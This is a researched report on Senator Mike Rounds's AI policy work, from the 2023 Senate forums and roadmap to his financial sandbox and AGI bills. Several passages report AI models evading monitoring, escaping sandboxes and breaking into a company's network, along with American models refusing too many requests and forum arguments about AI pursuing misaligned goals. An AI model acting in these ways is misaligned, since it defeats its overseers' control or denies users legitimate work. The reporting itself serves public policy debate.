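# Senator Mike Rounds on AI risk, regulation and innovation

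## The 2023 Senate forums and the 2024 AI roadmap

Mike Rounds is a Republican United States senator from South Dakota. A former state legislator and two-term governor, he won a third Senate term in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026). He holds three posts that involve him in artificial intelligence policy. He co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group that Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republican Rob Portman formed in 2019. Rounds later replaced Portman, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. He also chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, where he has been the top Republican since 2017, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. Finally, he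 chairs a Banking subcommittee, according to his office's *Rounds to Chair Senate Banking Subcommittee on Securities, Insurance, and Investment*. He will probably lose both chairs in January 2027, because the majority party fills them and Republicans lost the Senate in November. A headline beside Ryan's *Republicans Made a Clean Sweep in South Dakota Statewide Races* (2026) reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader and the state's other senator, would become minority leader.

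Rounds's work on a general AI policy began in May 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, met with him, Heinrich and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to discuss a comprehensive AI bill, as Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* reported. Having two senators from each party was practical because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Lawmakers already disagreed about whether to pass quick, specific measures on matters such as AI in political advertising or one framework for the whole technology. Rounds suggested a wide-ranging bill modeled on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law that covers many subjects. He also said that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" and was only giving other people's ideas a place to come together, which better described what the group went on to do.

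### How the forums worked

In his June 2023 speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer proposed an alternative to ordinary hearings, where each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated points. He thought AI would have changed by the time Congress had learned enough that way. He wanted to put developers, executives, researchers, union leaders and skeptics in one room to argue with each other. He named Rounds as one of the four senators in the group, but called the framework his own.

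The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023. Three briefings for senators preceded the forums, the last of which was classified. After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part. The four senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues. The forums were closed to the public, but the group later published a list of participants with links to their written statements.

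Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators attended the first forum. Of the 31 names on its list, 16 are from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and three are union presidents. Some of Rounds's fellow Republicans complained about that balance. Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* reported that Senator Lindsey Graham compared the event to tackling alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said that big companies favor regulation because only they can afford to deal with regulators. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to holding the forum behind closed doors. Rounds answered that the goal had been to gather as much information as possible from the business community, and that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader,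 was "very supportive".

### What Rounds told the first forum

Fox News obtained Rounds's prepared remarks, and *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts* (Elkind, 2023) quoted them at length. Rounds spoke of calls for "a new Manhattan-like project", after the American program that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War. He used the comparison to make a point about talent and national strength, not to warn about a dangerous invention, and asked whether the project would have existed if the country had not let Albert Einstein and other foreign scientists settle there. He then said that AI would be a main tool of "the modern warfighter" and that America had to lead in it.

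The one harm Rounds described was that people would begin to doubt what they saw, because generated text was already hard to tell from a human speech and photographs and video would soon follow. On regulation, he warned against "simple solutions to complex problems" and said that "what role Congress should play" was a matter for debate at this and later forums. Elkind, the reporter, summarized this as a debate over how the government should regulate AI, "if at all", but the quoted remarks leave open how and when Congress should act without arguing that it should stay out.

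The people in the room went a little further, all raising a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). They disagreed as soon as he turned to specific proposals, including one from Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a new federal agency. The question was so broad that raising a hand committed nobody to much, and Rounds's caution about Congress's role fits the outcome fairly well.

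### Handing ideas to the committees

The last forums, including one on doomsday scenarios, took place on December 6, 2023. By then, reporters wanted to know what bills would follow. Rounds said that the group had "five or six" in view but declined to name them. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* recorded his tactical reason, which was that committees would be less willing to accept the ideas and work on them if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" at the start. He said it was better to hand the ideas over, and "then afterwards we can grin and say we had a part in that."

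Senate committees guard their jurisdictions, and AI falls under nearly all of them. A bill drafted by four senators outside the committee system would have meant a dozen committee chairs giving up some jurisdiction. Rounds wanted each committee to write its own part, with some of the results passed through the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. He conceded that the AI provisions in that year's NDAA were "not going to be enough" and said that Congress would have to make AI part of its focus each year. He did not mind that the European Union was about to finish its AI Act, a single law for the whole field. He said that if the Europeans treated the matter as regulation, they would "chase AI development to the United States", and he worried that American rules might chase it to adversaries.

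At an Axios event in February 2024, Rounds said the coming report would offer "very general guidelines," covering what the group had learned, some recommendations, and ideas for types of legislation. "We're not so much telling everybody what to do," he said, adding that he wanted to "invite the committees to get active." Asked whether an AI bill would reach the Senate floor before the November election, he hedged and pointed to the NDAA and spending bills. He also wanted the public to hear that AI was "not all scary stuff."

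### What the roadmap contains

All four senators signed the report, a 31-page roadmap published on May 15, 2024. Rounds therefore endorsed its recommendations jointly with the others, and the text does not show which ones he pressed for and which he accepted to reach agreement. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations. Nearly all open with a verb such as "encourages", "supports" or "consider", and most are addressed to unnamed "relevant committees".

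The senators are most definite about money. They want federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, the level proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. The commission had proposed $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after. The senators ask the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency spending to close the gap between current spending and that level. The money would fund research across federal agencies, chip design, shared computing for researchers, prize competitions, and AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute. Defense spending would be additional, but the senators give no figure for it. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*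 that Rounds and Young had been "quite eloquent" the day before about the need to spend the money.

The roadmap takes a light-touch approach to regulation, relying first on existing laws and agencies and adding narrow rules where something is missing. The senators write that consumer protection and civil rights laws must "consistently and effectively apply" to AI systems and to those who build and use them. They say an opaque system may be unacceptable where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated decision is made. They ask committees to look for gaps in their own fields, make sure regulators can get the information they need to enforce existing law, and "if necessary" place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses.

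The senators encourage companies to test their systems in detail before release and not to release any that fail to meet industry standards, which leaves both the testing and the standards to the private sector. They ask committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding what circumstances would warrant requiring evaluation before deployment, but do not propose such a requirement themselves. Experts at the forums had suggested sorting risky systems from harmless ones by the amount of computation, a model's size or its use. The senators prefer a regime based on what a system can do, with regular updates as research advances, protection for trade secrets and room for innovation. Where nobody can yet measure a capability directly, they suggest looking for a proxy.

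The roadmap devotes less space to long-term risk. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and in the chapter on risk the senators tell committees to consider short-, medium- and long-term dangers. The chapter on national security discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The senators note that experts have not agreed on a definition of AGI or on the threshold for reaching it. They ask committees to define it better, estimate how likely it is and how large the risks would be, and base policy on that analysis. They also want intelligence agencies to keep monitoring rivals' progress towards AGI. Finally, they request a framework for deciding when to put export controls on powerful AI systems, and another for deciding when a system would pose so grave a threat in an adversary's possession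 that the government should classify it, much as it does nuclear weapons data.

The rest of the roadmap covers a good deal of ground at about the same level of commitment.

| Subject | What the senators ask for |
|---|---|
| Work | Legislation on training and retraining; study of long-term displacement by general-purpose AI |
| Privacy | A "strong comprehensive" federal data privacy law |
| Liability | A look at whether developers, deployers and users need new or clearer standards |
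| Elections | Better watermarking and labels of origin for AI-made election content |
| Training data | A look at whether developers should have to disclose what they use |
| Social scoring | Consideration of a ban |
| Autonomous weapons | A look at whether to write parts of Pentagon policy into law |
| Health care | Legislation to support deployment and protect patients, with funding for research |

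The senators drafted no legislative text and set the committees no deadline. They proposed no new regulator, licensing regime, legal duty to test or penalties, and said nothing about whether federal AI law should override state law. They backed several existing bills by name. Two of these, the CREATE AI Act on shared research computing and the AI Grand Challenges Act on prizes, are on Rounds's own list of his AI work.

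### The reception

Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and attended the first forum, said that the focus on innovation and industry "overshadows the real-world harms that could result from AI systems." The Hill reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a roundtable that the roadmap had few legislative proposals and "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'". In *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI*, Nover quotes Kak and a colleague, who called the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress told Nover that most sections lacked detail and that the long process had left little time to legislate that year. Public Knowledge, whose president spoke at the privacy forum, credited the forums with educating policymakers but said the roadmap played down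 or omitted key public-interest values.

Several groups supported the roadmap. Richards found many of the Chamber's long-held positions in it, which supports the critics' view of whom it pleased. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, called it an important step towards responsible development. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds collected praise from the senator's home state in *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds’ AI Roadmap*, including from two university presidents and the state's newspaper association.

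Schumer gave the same defense that Rounds had been giving since December. "It's the committees that do the legislating," Schumer told the Senate, and he expected a good number of them to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of 2024. In the joint announcement carried by Giant FM's *Over The Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds, & Heinrich Reveal Bipartisan Roadmap*, Rounds looked forward to colleagues using their expertise "through regular order", meaning the normal committee process. Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument to Nover, saying that time was short and that regulatory agencies and the committees overseeing them were already in place to act quickly.

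Wiley's complaint is only partly fair, since the text does address bias, housing, fraud, child safety and the effects of AI on workers. Kak's is harder to answer, because on almost all of these issues the senators ask someone else to consider acting. The defense of the roadmap depended on the committees following through. Rounds's method spared the group a fight over jurisdiction but left nobody responsible for completing the work. In September 2026, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that even dire warnings about AI seemed unlikely to make Congress act, and that the only plausible step before the midterms was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

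Rounds released five AI bills on August 27, 2024, according to *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. Three were standalone bills and two were amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act. Mintz considered that act the best chance, "albeit a slim one", of passing AI legislation that year.

### The roadmap at home

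Two weeks earlier, on August 14, Rounds had appeared in Pierre before a committee of the South Dakota legislature that was studying how the state should regulate AI. In his handout, *Artificial Intelligence* (Rounds, 2024), he told the legislators that the roadmap supported a "light touch" approach that gives companies a reason to innovate in the United States. The phrase does not appear in the roadmap. Rounds's reading is reasonable, though Nover had used the same words as a criticism.

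The emphasis had also shifted. Rounds repeated from his May statement that the roadmap aimed at "mitigating potential long-term risks", without naming any. He then said AI could keep the country safe, help cure cancer, help solve the national debt crisis and raise demand for American energy. His handout left out the requests on testing, AGI and liability. It was only one page, and state legislators had no use for requests addressed to Senate committees. Still, they were considering rules of their own, and the South Dakota Legislature's *Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Regulation of Internet Access by Minors* (2024) summarized his testimony as a call to "incentivize the development of AI" and support education in it. On AI itself, the committee ended the year by endorsing a set of definitions.

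## Licensing, the financial sandbox bill and state AI laws

In September 2023, the month of the first AI Insight Forum, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a stricter approach than the light touch Rounds described in Pierre. Under their licensing regime, a developer would need government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would create an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with it. To get a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the company behind it. The two senators did not settle whether a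 company would need its license before training a model or only before releasing it.

### What Rounds thinks of licensing

Rounds's view of licensing has to be inferred, mainly from his general statements about regulation. The best evidence is *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Banking Hearing on AI*, from his Senate office. He told financial regulators to let Congress act and to "resist the urge to overregulate new technology". He also said that "halting progress can be more dangerous" because China had "no intention of slowing down". Licensing need not halt progress, but it would let an official hold back a particular model, so Rounds would probably oppose it.

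In the same remarks, however, he said Congress might have a role in making automated decisions transparent and explainable, especially in credit. He said lending algorithms "can't exist in a black box" and that human control was necessary. He called the effort to regulate AI without stifling innovation a "never-ending battle", according to The Dakota Scout's *Striking a balance*.

In July 2024 Rounds told Axios, "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." He expected each committee to create incentives and, in some cases, adapt existing rules. He was making a forecast about the Senate, not objecting to licensing, but a new licensing body would need the kind of general law he did not expect to see.

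### Would regulation drive developers away?

Rounds's main argument against heavy regulation is that strict rules drive AI development abroad, possibly to America's adversaries, as he warned Axios in December 2023. He added that the United States would learn from what the Europeans had done. His argument assumes that developers move, that they move because of the rules, and that rivals gain when they do.

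Moving staff and offices does not always free a developer from a law. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in Europe wherever they are based, so a Paris company that moved to California would still have to comply to keep its European customers. Congress could write an American licensing law the same way. The first premise is more convincing for a new company choosing where to start, or for one willing to give up a market.

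The second premise is harder to establish, because the leading American developers were ahead before the EU finished its law. Rounds himself has given other reasons for American strength, crediting foreign scientists at the first forum. In October 2025, according to The Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025), he said that winning required constantly improving technology and the electricity to run it. Rules could still change a close decision, but they are one factor among several.

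China could gain if licensing caused American developers to lose time or customers, though an American laboratory is unlikely to move there. Blumenthal and Hawley paired their licensing proposal with export controls on advanced models and hardware, which would limit what reached China but would not make up for lost time. The delay would depend on how long each license review took.

Events in June 2026 provide some evidence about customers. The Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government fully lifted the restrictions 18 days after imposing them. Five Democratic senators wrote that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner,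 Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They also wrote that after OpenAI models broke into a company's network, the company had to use a Chinese model to respond because American models refused too many requests.

A share price reflects investors' expectations, so it does not prove that customers left. But the episode supports Rounds's belief that rivals benefit when American models become harder to use. It gives less support to his case against regulation, because the senators blamed unpredictable, case-by-case orders and asked for a law with clear standards. Rounds did not sign their letter.

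### The financial sandbox bill

In finance, Rounds has turned his preference for flexible rules into detailed legislation. He first released his sandbox bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, in his August 2024 package, when Mintz thought it very unlikely to pass Congress. The package also included a proposal to make financial regulators report to Congress on their own use of AI and their oversight of it in the markets. Rounds reintroduced the sandbox bill in July 2025 with Republican Thom Tillis and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Andy Kim.

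Rounds promoted the sandbox bill at "Guardrails and Growth", his first hearing as chairman of the Banking subcommittee on securities, insurance and investment. In his opening remarks (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Securities, Insurance and Investments Subcommittee Hearing*), he argued that firms and regulators needed a safe place to experiment "without applying outdated rules that don't fit today's technology". He cited industry figures on fraud, including one card network's claim that AI had helped it prevent more than $50 billion of fraud in three years. He also said that insurers barely understood the risks of businesses using generative AI, and that Congress or standard-setting bodies needed to provide more clarity.

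Rounds's example of bad regulation was a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposal on investment firms' use of predictive technology. SDPB's *Rounds raises red flag about 'broad' proposed SEC rule* (2023) reported that the agency had made the rule broad on purpose and that Rounds thought it went too far. At the 2025 hearing, he said it would have raised costs and locked out smaller firms. He also said that he and Warner, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had led the opposition to it.

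The U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would require seven federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, to run AI Innovation Labs. Each lab would be a regulatory sandbox, where a firm may test a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. Only firms that one of the seven agencies already regulates could apply, and the product would have to make substantial use of AI. The bill excludes the business of insurance.

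Suppose that Prairie Loans, an invented online lender that is not a bank, wants an AI model to decide who gets a personal loan. It would apply to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Prairie's model combines hundreds of variables, and its decisions are hard to explain. Prairie would therefore ask the bureau to modify the rule, and would offer to send a more general explanation and let any rejected applicant ask for a human review.

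Prairie must explain why this alternative is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks. It must also show that the project:

- serves the public interest, improves access to a financial product, or promotes consumer or investor protection;
- improves efficiency, innovation, competitiveness, risk management, security or compliance;
- poses no systemic risk to the financial system;
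- is consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing;
- poses no national security risk.

The first test offers alternatives, so Prairie could pass it by showing that more people would get loans, without having to show that the project protects them better. A small lender should have little trouble passing the last three tests. Prairie must also propose an end date and limits on the project's size and growth, and submit a business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

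If Prairie applies on March 1, the bureau has 120 days, until June 29, to decide. The bureau must approve the application if Prairie shows that it "more likely than not" meets the requirements, although the bureau can add conditions. It may extend its deadline by 120 days, to October 27. If it has not decided by then, the application is approved automatically.

During the test, the bureau could enforce the notice rule only as set out in Prairie's approved alternative. Other financial regulators generally could not enforce that rule against the project. Regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe practices, and could ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger or threatened financial markets. The test would last at least a year, and the bill sets no maximum. Regulators would report their findings to Congress each year without naming the firms.

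If the bureau refused, it would have to give its reasons in writing and wait 30 days before taking any enforcement action over the proposed project. Prairie could amend its application and try again, but could resubmit a substantially similar one no more than twice.

The bill lets firms seek relief from agency regulations but does not authorize waivers of the statutes behind them. That limits what Prairie could gain, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The bureau could relax its more detailed rule, but the statutory duty would remain. The bill also does not bar borrowers or state officials from suing. Still, firms could seek relief from rules on explaining credit decisions, so whether the bill upheld Rounds's own principle that lending algorithms should not be black boxes would depend on how regulators handled each application.

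### Consumer groups and the sponsors

Consumer groups think the bill gives firms too much leeway. Consumer Reports (2025) objected to the bill's apparent premise that companies may exempt themselves from consumer protection law "simply because they are using AI". In *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), 64 organizations warned that almost any company using AI could seek a full waiver in return for "hollow alternatives".

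By July 2026 similar language was in the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, and 78 groups asked the Senate to remove it. In their letter, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (Americans for Financial Reform, 2026), they said AI credit systems tend to amplify existing discrimination and automated fraud detection could unjustly freeze people's accounts. They accepted that AI could cut costs and widen access, but saw no reason to exempt it from rules firms already follow.

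The sponsors say the labs would protect consumers. Rounds described "a controlled environment" that would balance innovation with consumer protection, according to their press release, reproduced in Dakota War College's *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*. Kim said the bill put "critical parameters in place to look after the public interest". The US Chamber of Commerce supports the bill. According to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026), supporters say it would give businesses flexibility while regulators evaluate the risks.

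The critics exaggerate when they describe AI operating without any supervision or enforcement under the 2025 text. They also speak of waiving laws, but the bill refers to regulations. Their complaint about the low threshold for approval is stronger, because an agency would have to approve an application that was only slightly more likely than not to qualify. An overworked agency could also approve one by missing a deadline. Rounds could meet much of this criticism by amending the bill to treat a missed deadline as a refusal and to require every applicant to show that its alternative protects consumers as well as the original rule does.

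The proposal has gone further than Mintz expected. The House Financial Services Committee approved its version by 33 votes to 19 in May 2026, according to Mass Insider (2026), and sent the amended bill to the full House in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, 2026). Citizen Portal reported that the Senate Banking Committee voted 15 to 9 for Rounds's amendment adding the labs to the CLARITY Act. Democrats and a handful of Republicans blocked that act in the Senate in September (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026), and it was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Any version not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

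### State laws

In June 2025, Republicans were debating whether to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate version at the time would have made certain broadband grants conditional on states not regulating AI. In Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, Rounds said the difficulty for states was that Congress took so long to pass anything. But he said AI's long-term development would require "a consistent policy throughout the United States".

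On July 1 Rounds joined the 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium. South Dakota Attorney General Marty Jackley thanked him and Thune in his office's statement, *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025). Jackley said the provision would have stopped states from enforcing laws on deepfake child pornography and election integrity. He had helped draft South Dakota's child pornography legislation and personally asked both senators for their support.

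Rounds's remark and his vote are compatible if he wants a national policy in place before states lose their power to act. The moratorium would have held back state rules for a decade without creating federal ones. But the vote is weak evidence that he held this view. Jackley gave Thune the same thanks, even though Thune had expected some version of the moratorium to survive. Rounds may have objected to the provision, or he may just have joined a nearly unanimous Senate once the provision was clearly going to fail.

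A better test would be a bill that combined new federal duties with preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have offered one that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Rounds's 2025 remark does not show whether he would accept that exchange, or whether he would let states go further than a federal standard.

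### The debate over frontier models in late 2026

Rounds took part in a Banking Committee hearing on AI innovation and affordability in June 2026. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Discusses AI at Senate Banking Committee Hearing* (2026) lists the hearing's subject and witnesses but does not quote him. By September, AI companies' warnings about their most advanced systems, or frontier models, had made the question of guardrails more urgent.

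Republicans disagreed about the answer. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", while House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished. Tillis wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law. Thune went further, saying that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) later quoted him as saying that the threats were real.

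Thune was also working on an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not released the text by mid-September. It is unclear how Rounds views that bill or how he has responded to the industry's calls to slow down. He warned about halting progress in an earlier debate, before the incidents that prompted those calls, so his warning is a poor guide to what he thinks of the calls now.

He also appears not to have commented publicly on the accord that Trump and AI company leaders signed on September 29. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord would include internal and external reviews of the technology. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

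Two weeks later, Rounds signed a letter to the White House with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Cantwell opposes a light-touch approach and had just released her own principles for AI regulation (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* quotes the letter as saying that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unexpected actions, such as evading monitoring or escaping sandboxes (isolated computer environments for testing).

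The two senators called for "a coordinated national response around standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to speed up its work on safety standards, and its AI center to have enough money and expertise to keep pace with frontier models. They also wanted that center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified outside testers would add to that work.

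The statement was joint, so it does not show which requests Rounds pressed for. But the account of danger he put his name to is much more specific than his warning at the first forum about convincing fakes. The request for government testing also goes beyond the roadmap's advice that companies test their own systems.

Safety groups wanted Congress to go further. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add stricter rules (ARI, 2026). Rounds and Cantwell asked the administration to expand the government's ability to test frontier models. The government could do this without requiring developers to get permission before releasing them.

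## The doomsday forum and the bill on artificial general intelligence

Rounds already knew of the dangers in the Cantwell letter. Nearly three years earlier, on December 6, 2023, he had helped run the eighth AI Insight Forum, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The forum was about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control.

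According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), Schumer and Young led the forum's first hour, on long-term risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on possible solutions. Schumer asked whether AI could surpass the smartest humans or help someone create a deadly pathogen, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed its development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rounds has returned to that last question more than to the others.

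The witnesses included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. One participant told Axios that the moment was "kind of surreal" and that people gave widely different answers or declined to answer. Schumer would not tell the reporter his own number.

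### Loss of control or hype

Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, gave the senators one of the bleakest assessments. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that developers would probably soon build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and that progress would not stop at the human level. Developers "grow" these systems by training them on data and do not understand how they work internally, so nobody knows how to give them goals that match people's. A system with other goals could harm people without any hostility, much as humans have driven other species to extinction in pursuing their own interests. Bourgon thought human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem,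 though he did not think the AI of 2023 posed that threat.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, told the same forum that he could see no plausible path to extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he broke one scenario into steps and estimated the chance of each over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He gave less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and the same for the rogue system gaining the means to kill everyone. Using the upper limits:

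1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng offered this as an illustration of the method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. If each step is ten times as likely as he supposed, the risk rises a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000. The steps are also connected, because an AI capable enough to obtain such weapons would probably be better at avoiding detection. The figure covers only one route to extinction, so a full estimate would have to add the others. Bourgon's conclusion is no easier to check, because he gave no calculation. His case rests on MIRI's judgment that alignment is far from solved and on a comparison of AI's possible effect on humanity with humanity's effect on other species.

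The two men also disagreed about what Congress should regulate. Bourgon wanted a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, companies would test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could stop a project in a national security emergency. Ng wanted rules for applications, such as medical devices and lending software, with stricter rules for products that reach more people. He compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors, which can go into a car or a weapon. He also accused some large companies of promoting fear to win licensing rules that would keep out competitors.

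Bourgon and Ng did agree that the government needed more expertise. Both suggested more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bourgon wanted it to evaluate dangerous capabilities, while Ng wanted it to work out which fears were realistic. Ng also suggested more money for the Energy Department. In a letter he signed with Cantwell in 2026, Rounds asked for stronger testing at the same two agencies, which somebody could support without accepting Bourgon's view of extinction.

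### What Rounds said afterward

Three of the organizers drew different lessons in public. Young told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them. Schumer said some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he called for enforceable guardrails to prevent "a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies" and for federal help with alignment research to reduce existential risk. Schumer presented these as points everyone could agree on, but Rounds did not repeat them to reporters.

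Rounds's reported comments that day were about moving bills through committees and keeping AI development away from America's adversaries. He gave no probability of disaster, and he appears never to have published an estimate of the chance of extinction or loss of control, or to have said directly whether he considers either likely. His silence does not reveal his view, since a senator might avoid the subject because he thinks the risk is tiny, distrusts such numbers or sees no advantage in discussing it.

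### The bill on AGI

The roadmap he signed five months later asked committees to define AGI better and assess its risks. Rounds took up part of that work on July 31, 2025, when he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), with no cosponsors listed. The bill would require the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by April 1, 2026.

The bill defines AGI as a system with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" on most cognitive tasks, unlike narrow systems built for specific ones. The word "potential" makes the definition broad, since a system could qualify before it had matched human intelligence. The bill sets no test for that potential and does not define "most cognitive tasks". These gaps matter little for a planning committee, but a law that put duties on developers would need a clearer threshold.

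The committee's leaders would be the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other named members are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau;
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget;
- the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

The secretary could add people from the military departments, other parts of the Pentagon and defense innovation centers. The list leaves out the under secretary for policy, who normally helps approve autonomous weapons, but the secretary could add that official too.

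The committee would have ten months to prepare its report. The deputy secretary would send the findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish everything except a classified annex. All the bill's requirements would end on December 31, 2027, which would give the committee eleven months to act on the report.

### What Congress enacted

Congress created a very similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the law's AI provisions by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), the committee has the same two leaders and three dates. Before the final votes, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quoted the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The table compares the five duties in Rounds's bill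 with those in the later version.

| Duty in S. 2604 | Main concern | Fiscal 2026 NDAA |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze how current AI and related technology could lead to AGI | Forecasting | Kept |
| Assess adversaries' progress towards AGI | Adversaries | Kept, and widened to advanced AI in general |
| Analyze AGI's military uses and implications | Adoption | Study of the effects on networks, training, resources and commanders |
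| Write a strategy for adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails, funding and measurable goals | Adoption, with guardrails | "Risk-informed" strategy that also covers oversight and technical guardrails |
| Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of AGI and develop defenses | Adversaries | Kept, and widened to advanced AI in general |
| None | Guardrails and adoption | Policy for evaluating, adopting, governing and reducing the risks of AI more advanced than any that exists |

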